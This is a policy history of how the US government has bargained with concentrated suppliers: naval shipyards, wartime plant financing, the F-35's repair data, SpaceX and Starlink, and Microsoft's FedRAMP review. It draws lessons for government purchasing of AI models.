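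Government plants had to build the first ship of each type and every second one after that, along with the main engines, armour and guns. One aircraft carrier was exempt, and the President could set the rule aside in any year if he found it inconsistent with the public interest. Government factories also had to make at least 10 per cent of the new naval aircraft and engines. The President could expand their use if private bidders appeared to be colluding, or if the only possible supplier asked for more than its costs and a reasonable profit. Congress had in effect written into law the Navy's threat to switch from private suppliers to government factories, at least for aircraft.

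The first orders followed the rule closely. Marine Review's *Bids Received for Building Twelve Naval Vessels* (1934) reported that the Navy had invited private bids for 12 of that year's 24 new ships and was expected to give the other 12 to navy yards.

The Act also required companies to pay the Treasury any profit above 10 per cent of the contract price (11.1 per cent of cost) and to open their books to government inspectors. Subcontractors had to accept the same terms on any contract above $10,000.

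The weak point was the definition of cost. Suppose a builder spent $8 million on a naval ship and sold it for $10 million. It would owe the Treasury $1 million of its $2 million profit. But if it counted $1 million of overhead from its merchant ships as a cost of the naval ship, it would owe nothing.

Within weeks of the Act's passage, shipbuilders and their suppliers met to discuss how they should all count overhead. The president of United Dry Docks told the others, "This thing will go along all right until somebody turns back some money." An official of New York Shipbuilding later testified that they were only trying to find out what the law meant, and that naval work did carry more overhead because of inspections and design changes.

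He may have been right about the overhead, but the government had no good way to tell. The report of a ship's profit came three or four years after work on it began. To check how a yard had divided its overhead, auditors would also have had to examine its commercial jobs. The Senate committee concluded that nobody could enforce the cap without "a huge police force of accountants". It blamed the problem partly on the Navy's failure to use its own yards to gauge costs, since a buyer that knows what a ship should cost can judge the price without auditing the seller.

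The U.S. Congress loosened the rules as the Navy grew. It later applied the cap to all the contracts a company completed in a tax year, so a loss on one ship could offset a high profit on another. In 1940 it provided that the 10 per cent rule should not delay aircraft orders as long as the government's own plants were working at full capacity. The yardstick argument lasted much longer, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1966) was still giving it as a reason for building new ships in naval shipyards.

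### The Defense Plant Corporation

The government had bargained less successfully over ships in the First World War. Bethlehem Steel insisted on high prices, and the government later accused it in court of fraud. In the mid-1930s a special master, appointed by the court to examine the facts, found no fraud. He said the government had known the prices were high and had agreed to them because it needed Bethlehem's organisation and could not make an unwilling company do the work. Seizing the shipyards would not have produced the ships. He also defended Bethlehem's wartime profit of 22 per cent on the grounds that shipbuilders had made higher profits in peacetime. The Navy's failure to control prices in the 1920s had therefore weakened the government's claim about 1918.

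When the United States began to rearm in 1940, many companies could not afford new factories or feared having no use for them after the war. The government first offered contracts under which a company financed a plant and the government repaid it over five years, then took ownership. By 1941 it had largely replaced these with a simpler arrangement through the Defense Plant Corporation, part of a federal lending agency called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The Defense Plant Corporation paid for the buildings and machinery and owned them. A company ran the plant, paid a small rent and could buy it after the emergency for its construction cost less depreciation.

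The Defense Plant Corporation built 935 facilities for the War Department alone. One of them, a Chrysler engine plant in Chicago, had more floor space than the whole American aircraft engine industry had occupied at the start of 1941. PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* says the government had a dominant position in aircraft manufacture, nonferrous metals, machine tools, synthetic rubber and shipping by the end of this spending. The government had paid for all the wartime synthetic rubber plants and nearly all the new capacity for aluminium and magnesium.

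A government that pays for a supplier's factory can also choose which supplier to strengthen, and in aluminium public money created competition. Alcoa had been almost the only American producer until the government financed two plants for a rival, Reynolds. Time's wartime article *More Aluminum* described Alcoa's near-monopoly as "gone or going". After the war the government sold most of its own aluminium plants to Reynolds and another newcomer, Kaiser, which gave every buyer of aluminium a better alternative to Alcoa than before.

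In most of the other sales, officials simply wanted to get the factories into civilian use before companies built new ones. They usually tried first to sell each plant to whoever had run it during the war. Engine plants sold easily because other manufacturers could use them, but aircraft assembly halls were too large for most other products, and hardly anyone wanted an ammunition plant. Shiman and Webster report that the Navy's Bureau of Ships recovered 30 per cent of its investment in shipyards.

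The government was in the worst position where it had built on a contractor's land. Such a building was worth far more to that contractor than to anyone else, which invites hold-up. The Navy had paid for most of the wartime expansion at Grumman's aircraft plant on Long Island. It sold two of the four new factories to Grumman and leased it the other two. At one point Grumman was shaping aluminium canoes on its own press in a Navy building on Grumman land. Some of this mixed ownership lasted until the end of the Cold War.

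### Government-owned, contractor-operated plants

The Army used another arrangement for ammunition, guns and tanks, which survives today. The government owned each plant as a military installation and paid a company its costs plus a fixed fee to run it. A few military staff stayed on site to inspect the work. The Army's Ordnance Department had 77 of these government-owned, contractor-operated plants during the war.

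The arrangement let the Army use companies' skills while keeping ownership of the factory. Chrysler had never made a tank when the government asked it to in 1940. It signed a contract for a plant near Detroit that August, finished the first tank the following April, and built about a quarter of the 88,410 tanks that American industry produced from 1940 to 1945. After the war the Army took over running the plant.

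Most of the national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, work in much the same way. The University of California ran Los Alamos on its own from 1943 until 2006, and two other organisations have run it since, with the same site and largely the same staff. A government in this position can replace the contractor without replacing the machines, so it can switch more easily than an agency whose provider owns everything. It still depends on the people who know how to do the work, as it did with Bethlehem, and has to keep them when the contractor changes.

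As both owner and customer, the government could also order and pay for expensive safety measures without having to persuade a supplier. In 1926 lightning set off munitions left over from the First World War at a naval depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey. The Navy studied the disaster and built a replacement in the Nevada desert, with small buildings set far apart. Army engineers followed similar principles in the Second World War, and one ordnance plant in Illinois covered one and a half times the area of Manhattan. Shiman and Webster note that these safety requirements virtually ruled out private investment in such plants.

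A contractor on a fixed fee also keeps none of the money it saves, so it has less reason to make the harmful cost cuts that Hart and colleagues describe. It can still neglect safety to meet production targets, and the government may let it. Many powder and explosives works were contaminated with chemicals by the end of the war.

The worst failures were at nuclear weapons sites. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium parts for warheads. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell took over. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969. In 1989 federal agents searched the plant with a warrant, even though the government owned it. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

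The Energy Department had full authority to inspect Rocky Flats and could verify what the contractor was doing, so in principle the government met the third test. But the department was also responsible for delivering warheads on time, which gave its officials strong reasons not to inspect closely or stop production. In 1988 Congress created a separate body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to oversee safety at the department's weapons sites. A government that ran its own AI systems might need a similar outside inspector.

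### Why production moved to companies

After 1945 private shipbuilders had too little commercial work to stay open, and officials believed the country would need their yards in another war. The Navy therefore gave them more of its orders to keep them in business, which left less work for the government's own yards. Private yards built 83 of the 107 new warships between 1955 and 1961, while navy yards turned mainly to maintenance and repair.

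The private builders also claimed to be cheaper, and complained for years that navy yards had higher labour costs. Shiman and Webster report that studies did not support this complaint. The Navy replied that if its yards were uneconomical, it was because they could not choose their work and had to keep every kind of workshop ready for an emergency.

The charge that public plants were slow and out of date had more truth in it. During the Vietnam War, the government's small-arms ammunition plants were still using Second World War machines based on First World War technology. One in Minnesota made 100 rounds a minute, when newer equipment could make 1,200. Idle plants were also slow to restart. In 1950 a TNT plant needed eight months to begin production and 20 months to reach full output, although by the 1960s the Army had cut these times to three and eight months. A buyer cannot credibly threaten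 to switch to a plant that would open too late to meet its needs. AI chips lose their value as a reserve much faster than machinery for making cartridges.

Companies had a stronger position in aircraft and missiles. The government had once bought airframes, engines and instruments separately and assembled them itself. By the mid-1950s the parts of a jet depended so closely on one another that the Air Force made a single company responsible for designing the whole aircraft, choosing the subcontractors and assembling it. One officer supervised each programme. The government was reluctant to use its full buying power against such companies. One practical reason, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aerospace industry, was that if it drove them into bankruptcy, its own arsenals might be unable to supply as much, as well or as quickly.

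Officials also objected to public manufacturing on principle because they thought it harmed free enterprise. In 1966 the Defense Department adopted a policy of owning as few industrial facilities as it could. By that year the number of government-owned industrial plants had already fallen to 216, from 261 in 1960. The Army closed the manufacturing side of its Watertown arsenal in 1967, Springfield in 1968 and the Frankford arsenal in Philadelphia in 1977.

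The government kept paying for factories for years after the war. Between 1946 and 1955, the value of Boeing's own facilities grew from $16 million to $53 million, while that of the government property it used grew from $7.4 million to $150 million. By then the government owned about three-quarters of the property Boeing used, measured by value. But Boeing employed the engineers, so if the Air Force had taken its property back, it would have had a large factory and nobody to design the next bomber.

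The arsenals had employed people who could design a weapon, draw up the production plans and run a small trial line before a company made it in quantity. That experience helped them judge whether a contractor's price or excuse was reasonable. As the work moved to companies, the government lost much of the knowledge it needed to supervise them. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) connects this loss to the military's present dependence on rented AI. The loss had begun by 1958, when companies were already doing 90 per cent of the Army's research and development, though Toh and Mullins date it mainly from the end of the 1970s. Mergers among contractors later reduced the number of alternatives further.

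In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government build and run some AI systems itself, partly so that it could bring work in-house when private offers were poor. They consider hiring skilled staff critical to the plan. The Navy's experience supports this: in 1933 it owned eight shipyards but had nobody to check a private builder's costs.

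## Suppliers the Pentagon could not replace: the F-35 and SpaceX

Once the US government had closed most of its own weapons plants, it depended on private contractors, and in the 1990s those contractors merged. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) describes a fall from 51 large aerospace and defence contractors to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Between 1990 and 1998 the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, and the number making fixed-wing military aircraft fell from eight to three. The number of warship builders fell more slowly, from eight in 1990 to two in 2020. By then only General Dynamics made tracked combat vehicles such as tanks.

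Military budgets shrank after the Cold War, and contractors tend to merge when budgets fall. New weapons programmes also start so rarely that a company which loses one competition may not be able to keep its designers until the next. The Defense Department usually awards more than half of its contract money competitively, but for aircraft, ships and other major equipment the share is 15 to 40 per cent.

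The department's report adds that studies have not found a strong link between these mergers and higher prices. But a dominant supplier can still use its position to affect what a government is allowed to know about its own equipment, as the F-35 fighter shows.

### The repair data the government did not buy

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, with engines from Pratt & Whitney, for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied governments. The United States has more than 800 of the aircraft and plans to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates that keeping the US fleet flying until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion.

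Mechanics need technical data to repair an aircraft. A manual may be enough for simple jobs, but an overhaul can require the manufacturer's drawings and production methods. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the government's legal rights to this data depend mostly on who paid to develop the part. The government can use and share the data freely if it paid for all of the development, but it gets much narrower rights if the contractor paid. A statute also gives the government unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, regardless of who paid. But the statute excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", which the big repair depots often need, so officials and contractors argue about which repairs the government has a right to do itself.

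Contractors can also divide a weapon into small parts for this purpose. If taxpayers funded most of a system but a company developed a few components with its own money, the government may not give the data on those components to a rival repair firm. The Department of Defense calls these "Swiss cheese" data rights, because the gaps make the rest of the data nearly useless for finding another supplier.

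F-35 maintainers cannot repair significant corrosion without the contractor's help because they lack the data, and they told GAO that the contractor has too few staff to meet the need. In March 2025 the programme was still buying an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts. The documents Lockheed provides are often out of date, so officials pay for access to the company's computer systems to see the current versions. If that access ended, the government would no longer have up-to-date instructions for maintaining its aircraft.

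The government lacks this information partly because the Defense Department often preferred in the past to have contractors maintain its weapons, so its programmes bought little data. Programmes also struggle to predict at the start which data they will need decades later, and asking for too much raises the price or drives bidders away. GAO recommended in 2014 that the F-35 programme work out what data it needed and what that would cost. The programme released its intellectual property strategy in July 2025.

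The Army did better with a new gun system for its Stryker armoured vehicle. Before choosing a supplier, it told the competing companies that it would favour bids offering more data rights, and it obtained a complete technical package. It had bought the basic vehicle earlier without such rights, and its repeated attempts to get them failed. In 2024 it gave the vehicle's original manufacturer a support contract worth about $534 million over five years, without competition.

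### Bonuses for an aircraft that was often not ready

Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 per cent, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 per cent. Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to corrosion, scarce parts and new aircraft that arrived unready because their software was late.

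The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all its buyers, had tried to raise these figures with bonuses. From 2020 to 2023 it offered Lockheed about $269 million to improve readiness and the supply of parts, and paid $114 million. Readiness and parts supply mostly stagnated or got worse. The contracts set the minimum for a readiness bonus well below what the armed services required, partly because the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations", officials told GAO.

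Each quarter the office and Lockheed also adjusted the measured rates to exclude problems that were not Lockheed's fault, such as maintenance that a service had put off. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the adjustment moved Lockheed into a higher band for the readiness bonus. GAO estimates that without any adjustments the company would have earned about $60 million in all. GAO found that the adjustments appeared to follow the contract, so some of the extra money may have been fair, but the government was still paying for higher readiness rates than its pilots experienced.

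In 2024 the office dropped the readiness bonus and rewarded only the supply of parts. It set the target at 77 per cent, one point above what Lockheed achieved in the last quarter of 2023 and lower than any target in the previous contract. Officials said this was partly meant to keep Lockheed engaged in talks about the next contract. The bonus was just over $3 million on a contract worth about $1.6 billion, or 0.2 per cent, too little to change much at Lockheed whatever the target.

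The department's inspector general wanted contracts to reward the readiness the services required. The department disagreed and said it could not change the current contract, which runs until 2028, without lengthy negotiations. In December 2025 the inspector general also reported that Lockheed had been paid in full to maintain aircraft that were ready only about half the time, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*.

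Lockheed's bargaining position explains only part of the F-35's poor readiness. The programme office blames years in which the services bought aircraft but neglected spare parts and repair workshops. Access to all of Lockheed's technical drawings would not have made up for the missing parts. The office now wants $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, over half of it for parts and repair materials. It aims to have the fleet able to fly at least one mission 80 per cent of the time by 2030.

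### Repair rights in Congress

Legislators have tried to pass a law giving the military the repair rights that the Pentagon did not get in its contracts. The White House and the heads of the armed services supported a military right to repair in 2025, but Congress removed it from the final defence policy bill for fiscal 2026, as Fox News reported. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services that when they buy new systems, they should plan to do major repairs themselves.

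The House Armed Services Committee put repair rights into its defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026). The Senate committee's bill would also punish contractors that falsely mark data as restricted (IPO, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*, 2026). Wrong markings are common. Officials who check samples of the data for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter told GAO that they sent back 80 per cent of deliveries because of them.

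In July 2026 the second-in-command of the Marine Corps told Congress that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems (Roll Call, *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues*, 2026). The House passed its bill that month by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate voted against taking up its own version. POGO (2026), a watchdog group that supports the change, reported in mid-September that the two chambers still had to agree on a text. In late October, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) still described the issue as contentious and said contractors feared losing revenue and control of their intellectual property.

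### How much the Pentagon could have demanded

The Pentagon cannot credibly threaten to replace the F-35s it already has. No other American company is producing a stealth fighter, and only Lockheed has the full data for the F-35. The government could take over more of the maintenance, and by March 2026 it had set up teams to plan the transfer, according to GAO. But it does not expect to move the supply of parts into a government-run fund before October 2028.

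The Pentagon has better leverage in its future orders, because it has yet to buy about 1,700 F-35s, most of its planned fleet. It could make technical data a condition of those orders. The Navy obtained a full technical package for the F/A-18 when it ordered the last batch of those aircraft. But delaying F-35 orders would also hurt the services waiting for the aircraft.

Lockheed would find it very hard to do without the programme, so the government's business easily passes the second test for most conditions. Data is a special case because, although copying the files costs almost nothing, handing them over would let other firms compete for repairs that now go to Lockheed and its suppliers. One per cent of the expected lifetime bill is $16 billion, so Lockheed may refuse to sell the data at a price the Pentagon considers reasonable, even while it needs the Pentagon's orders. The government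 could much more easily get Lockheed to accept a safety condition that only added some work.

The Pentagon could verify compliance better in some areas than in others. It knew how often its aircraft were ready, since its own units flew them, but it knew much less about spare parts. Since 2012 the government has owned the parts not installed on an aircraft, but it has no complete record of how many it bought or where they are, and the programme office did not enforce a contract requirement that Lockheed supply this information. When GAO asked how the office had calculated the bonuses, it received three different versions of the spreadsheet. The missing drawings did not cause that confusion, and with better records and firmer contracts the government could have made better use of the information it had.

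### A competitor enters the launch market

SpaceX's early history is evidence that a government can escape a concentrated market. For years the Air Force bought its large launches from United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed. SpaceX sued in 2014 for the chance to compete and won certification the next year. In 2016 it agreed to launch a GPS satellite for about $83 million, roughly 40 per cent less than the Air Force had expected to pay. ULA did not bid, so the saving came from the availability of a cheaper supplier rather than from competing bids.

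NASA deliberately chose two suppliers to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts of up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX's Dragon capsule has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, but it developed faults on the way, so NASA brought the capsule back empty and the crew returned in a Dragon. When NASA needed an alternative to Dragon in 2025, it still did not have one, although it had paid for one.

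### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine became dependent on SpaceX much faster. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the company sent terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, and the Ukrainian army was soon using them to run battlefield operations. Later that year Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships. In October he said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, but he reversed himself almost immediately.

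Musk could impose this use restriction because SpaceX controlled the coverage and Ukraine had no comparable network. In June 2023 the Defense Department announced that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract gave the department legal rights to a service it previously had little formal claim to. The department did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX could still refuse coverage for a particular operation.

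The United States also wanted SpaceX to keep Russian forces from using Starlink. In May 2024, after reports that they were using terminals, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Pentagon to hold the company accountable. A customer cannot easily check this kind of condition itself, because SpaceX operates the network and has the best information about which terminals connect and from where.

Other governments responded by looking for alternatives. In March 2025 the European Union recommended developing European satellite services, partly to support Ukraine (Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025)). Such services might eventually improve Europe's bargaining position, but Ukraine needed a working network during the war.

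### The threats of June 2025

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk over a tax and spending bill, President Donald Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately". He withdrew the threat that evening.

Two days later Warren wrote to the administration to ask what it would do if SpaceX stopped work (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). She noted that Dragon was the only American vehicle that could take astronauts to and from the space station, and that the Defense Department had awarded SpaceX $7.6 billion since 2003. She also listed powers the government might use, including the Defense Production Act, which some people wanted to invoke to seize control of the company, and a statute that lets the government use patents without a licence. But permission to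 use SpaceX's patents would not have produced a second Dragon, just as seizing Bethlehem Steel's shipyards would not have produced ships in the First World War.

On 9 June an official at GSA asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. The agencies had to give each contract's value and say whether a competitor could do the work. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cancel, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

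The scorecards collected almost exactly the information a government should have before it threatens to leave a supplier, but in this case the threat came first. When newspapers reported the result in July, SpaceX could see that the government had looked for a way out of the contracts and mostly failed to find one. Any later threat to cancel them would be less believable, at least until a rival was ready.

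Musk's retreat suggests that SpaceX also had something to lose. Retiring Dragon would have put at risk a NASA contract worth about $5 billion. Musk had said that week that he expected SpaceX to take in about $15.5 billion in 2025, with about $1.1 billion, or 7 per cent, from NASA. SpaceX also earned money from military work, and it needs federal licences to launch from the United States. Such a supplier would accept many conditions to keep the government's business, though SpaceX could survive the loss of NASA far more easily than Lockheed could survive the loss of the F-35. It is unclear from one withdrawn post which of these considerations led Musk to back down, or whether he ever meant the threat.

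SpaceX's main obligations are also easier to verify than Lockheed's. Everyone can see whether a rocket reaches orbit, and NASA reviews its crewed flights closely. But the department knows much less about who is using Starlink.

The military had already begun paying to keep other launch companies available. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned missions among three companies. SpaceX received 28 missions worth $5.9 billion, ULA received 19 worth $5.4 billion, and Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, received seven worth $2.4 billion. SpaceX's average price was about $210 million a mission. If it had flown the other 26 at that price, the government would have saved roughly $2.3 billion. That figure is only a rough estimate of the cost of keeping two alternatives, because the missions differ and SpaceX might have charged more if it had no rivals. Those companies could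 eventually replace SpaceX for some military launches, but the awards did not provide another way to carry astronauts.

### Fighters, rockets and AI models

The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapons maker's products, and the law lets it control fighter sales to allies. Lockheed and the Pentagon therefore depend on each other, and each can seriously damage the other. A leading AI developer has millions of other customers, so it can refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep nearly all its revenue, as Anthropic later did. SpaceX, which has commercial launches and Starlink subscribers, is somewhere between the two.

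On the other hand, an agency that dislikes its AI model can usually find another of similar quality from a different developer. Developers also replace their models within months, while a fighter may stay in service for half a century, so the agency gets many more chances to renegotiate. It has to use those chances before it is locked in to one provider's cloud.

Data-rights rules give the government a weaker claim to information about AI models than it had for the F-35, because private investors paid for the leading models while taxpayers paid for most of the aircraft's development. Even with that stronger claim, the government failed to collect much of the F-35 data it could have had. The Department of Defense warns that as it buys more commercial technology, it has more difficulty getting the detailed information needed to support a system without the original supplier. For an AI model,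 that information might include usage logs, safety test results or the weights themselves. An agency that wants any of it would do well to follow the Army's approach to the Stryker's gun system and make access to it a factor in scoring bids, while several developers are still competing for the contract.

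## Microsoft's government cloud and its federal security review

Microsoft sells Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive information, to American agencies and defence contractors. In 2020 federal reviewers asked how it protects data travelling between its servers. They never got a full answer, but they approved the product in December 2024, largely because so many agencies were already using it.

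In March 2026, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some spoke anonymously, and Microsoft disputes parts of their account. Microsoft gave in to two other government security demands, in 2023 and 2025, so the agencies' dependence on the company cannot be the whole explanation.

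### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

The White House budget office set up FedRAMP in 2011, when it was pushing agencies to replace their own servers with rented clouds. Until then, each agency vetted each service itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. FedRAMP let them share one review. GSA now runs the programme, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026). The strictest of its three levels, High, covers information whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

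A service like GCC High goes through three checks. First, the provider hires an outside firm to assess the service against the federal standards. An agency that wants to use it then evaluates it separately and decides whether to accept the risk. Finally, FedRAMP's staff review the whole file and, if they are satisfied, authorise the service for use across the government.

The assessment firms need FedRAMP's approval to do this work, but the provider hires and pays them, so a firm that is too critical may lose a client. FedRAMP knew of this problem and encouraged the firms to tell its reviewers in confidence anything they were unwilling to put in an official report. GSA told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

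An agency can start using a service once it finishes its own evaluation, without waiting for FedRAMP. FedRAMP also lists the service as "in process" on a public website where agencies look for cloud products. A slow review therefore costs a provider less than it would if agencies had to wait for approval, and each agency that signs up in the meantime makes it more disruptive for FedRAMP to refuse approval.

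### The missing diagrams

The Justice Department was the first agency to put GCC High through this process. Some of its officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in a cloud, and its rules barred non-US citizens from working on its computer systems without a waiver. The department's specialists believed GCC High could meet those needs. Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the file that April.

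FedRAMP had just become stricter because GAO had found that some agencies' evaluations were poor. FedRAMP's reviewers noticed that Microsoft had not supplied a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves through a system and where it is encrypted and decrypted. They asked for a diagram of each service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers agreed to start with the email service, Exchange Online.

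Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not say where along the data's path encryption happened. FedRAMP gave the company a template showing the detail it wanted, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still fell short. Members of the review team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this information.

Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, apparently had similar trouble. A former reviewer said both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder. It found it easier to discipline the assessor than the provider, and put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation.

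In the summer of 2023 Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper version of GCC High that FedRAMP had already authorised. A senior White House security official, Chris DeRusha, called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, who came away believing the White House would support him if he stood firm. In October Conrad told Microsoft that he was ending the review of GCC High and that the company would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, and still could not see how the service encrypted its data.

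### From refusal to approval

Microsoft's representative, a former Army official named John Bergin, asked the Justice Department to use its influence. That December, Bergin and Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, met with Conrad at GSA's headquarters in Washington. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what Justice and the assessor had already found. According to two people who were there, Rogers supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work.

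Meanwhile, GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defence companies such as Boeing. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High to them as meeting those standards. As the dispute continued, some contractors began to fear that they were breaking the rules and might lose their contracts. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

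In the summer of 2024, Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's first permanent director in three years, as GovCIO's *FedRAMP Has a New Director Amid Policy Update* reported. He restarted the review within about a month. A new team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence of how the system worked. It was able to examine only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for security weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them. The team concluded that it lacked confidence in the system's overall security.

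According to the same summary of findings, the team thought it better to approve the product with conditions and keep some oversight, because a refusal would affect several agencies already using it. FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 and attached a report warning agencies that the product carried unknown risks.

### Microsoft's reply

Bergin told ProPublica that Microsoft's diagrams always lacked something "because there was no standard" for drawing them. A Microsoft spokesperson said providers had to guess how much detail FedRAMP wanted. The company also says it supplied comprehensive documentation, never received the new team's critical findings, and has met the conditions of its authorisation. Lorimer (2026) defended the product on Microsoft's behalf in *Built on Trust* the day the story appeared. He called the reporting flawed and said authorisations normally come with plans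 to fix any remaining problems.

Conditions of that kind are common. The complaint about standards is weaker, since FedRAMP had provided a template and other companies had satisfied its reviewers. Microsoft may have found the diagrams much harder to produce. Two people who had helped build its government services said its engineers struggled to map those services because they rest on decades-old code. Amazon and Google, by contrast, designed their clouds from scratch. Microsoft acknowledges that its systems are complex and says it is continuously working to separate and strengthen them.

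If that is right, the same condition was easy for Amazon to meet but hard for Microsoft. An accurate diagram might also have exposed weaknesses that Microsoft would then have had to fix.

### Why FedRAMP did not refuse

By late 2024, the Justice Department could not easily replace GCC High, which its staff used every day, and defence contractors would have had to move too. Switching would have been far easier in 2020, when the department was only starting to use the system. FedRAMP therefore had its best chance to insist on the diagrams in the first year, and lost bargaining power the longer it waited.

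Microsoft's anger at the October 2023 decision suggests that the authorisation was worth a great deal to it. The government therefore passed the second test, but it could not credibly threaten to refuse authorisation. A smaller threat might have worked better. FedRAMP could have tried to close GCC High to new agencies until the diagrams arrived, which would have cost Microsoft sales without forcing existing users to move.

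The officials who had chosen the product also had reasons to defend it. Rogers had won praise for modernising the department's technology, and she would have been the responsible official if hackers had broken into a system FedRAMP had refused to approve. Eric Mill, who then ran cloud strategy at GSA, said staff there believed she was unwilling to pressure Microsoft. Her department prosecutes contractors that make false claims about their security, so its support was especially useful to the company.

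Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with her decisions about GCC High and that she stands by the department's evaluation. Nothing in the published record shows that she expected a job. The Justice Department also had a reasonable argument that the cloud was an improvement on the old government data centres. But once the largest known customer had sided with Microsoft, FedRAMP could hardly threaten the company with losing that customer.

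The shortage of reviewers explains some of the delay. The 480 hours amount to twelve weeks' work for one person, spread over three and a half years. FedRAMP also had a long queue of other products and faced pressure to move faster. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) complained that September that a switch to another approval route had left providers facing "indefinite uncertainty". More staff could have examined more of the services in GCC High, but they would still have lacked the documents that Microsoft did not supply.

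The difficulty of verifying Microsoft's compliance made these problems worse. One reviewer told Justice officials that every time the team saw inside one of Microsoft's "black boxes", it found a problem. Without the diagrams, neither FedRAMP nor its customers could tell whether the system encrypted data properly at each step. This also weakened the reviewers' position in the argument over approval, because they could point only to unknown risks while the agencies could describe exactly what a refusal would disrupt.

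### The 2023 email intrusion and the free logs

The break-in that led to DeRusha's call also led to a concession from Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account of the break-in. The board, a group of federal officials and private experts, found that hackers linked to China had accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

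The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify a user's identity. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked. Another flaw let the hackers use the same key on business and government accounts. With the key and this flaw, they could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online.

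Microsoft's customers had to pay extra for the mailbox access logs that could show whether intruders had got in. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it had bought the premium licence that included these logs and its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual entries. The Commerce Department did not have that licence. Microsoft switched on the extra logging after the attack, but Commerce still could not see what had happened earlier because Microsoft had not collected the records. British investigators also lacked the logs they needed to check what Microsoft told them.

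Microsoft disclosed the attack on 11 July. Just over a week later, it promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* to provide detailed email logs and more than 30 other kinds of record to customers worldwide at no extra charge. It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. The logs reached all federal civilian agencies in February 2024, after a six-month pilot, according to CISA, the government's cyber defence agency.

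CISA had wanted this change well before the attack. Its teams had spent several years identifying important logs that cost extra, according to Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023). Its director said it had worked with Microsoft on the issue for more than a year. The timing suggests that public embarrassment at least hastened the agreement, though the two may already have been close to one. Microsoft also conceded fairly little. It gave up some revenue, but it did not have to redesign its cloud and could still sell longer storage and other premium features. Customers could easily check that the logs had arrived.

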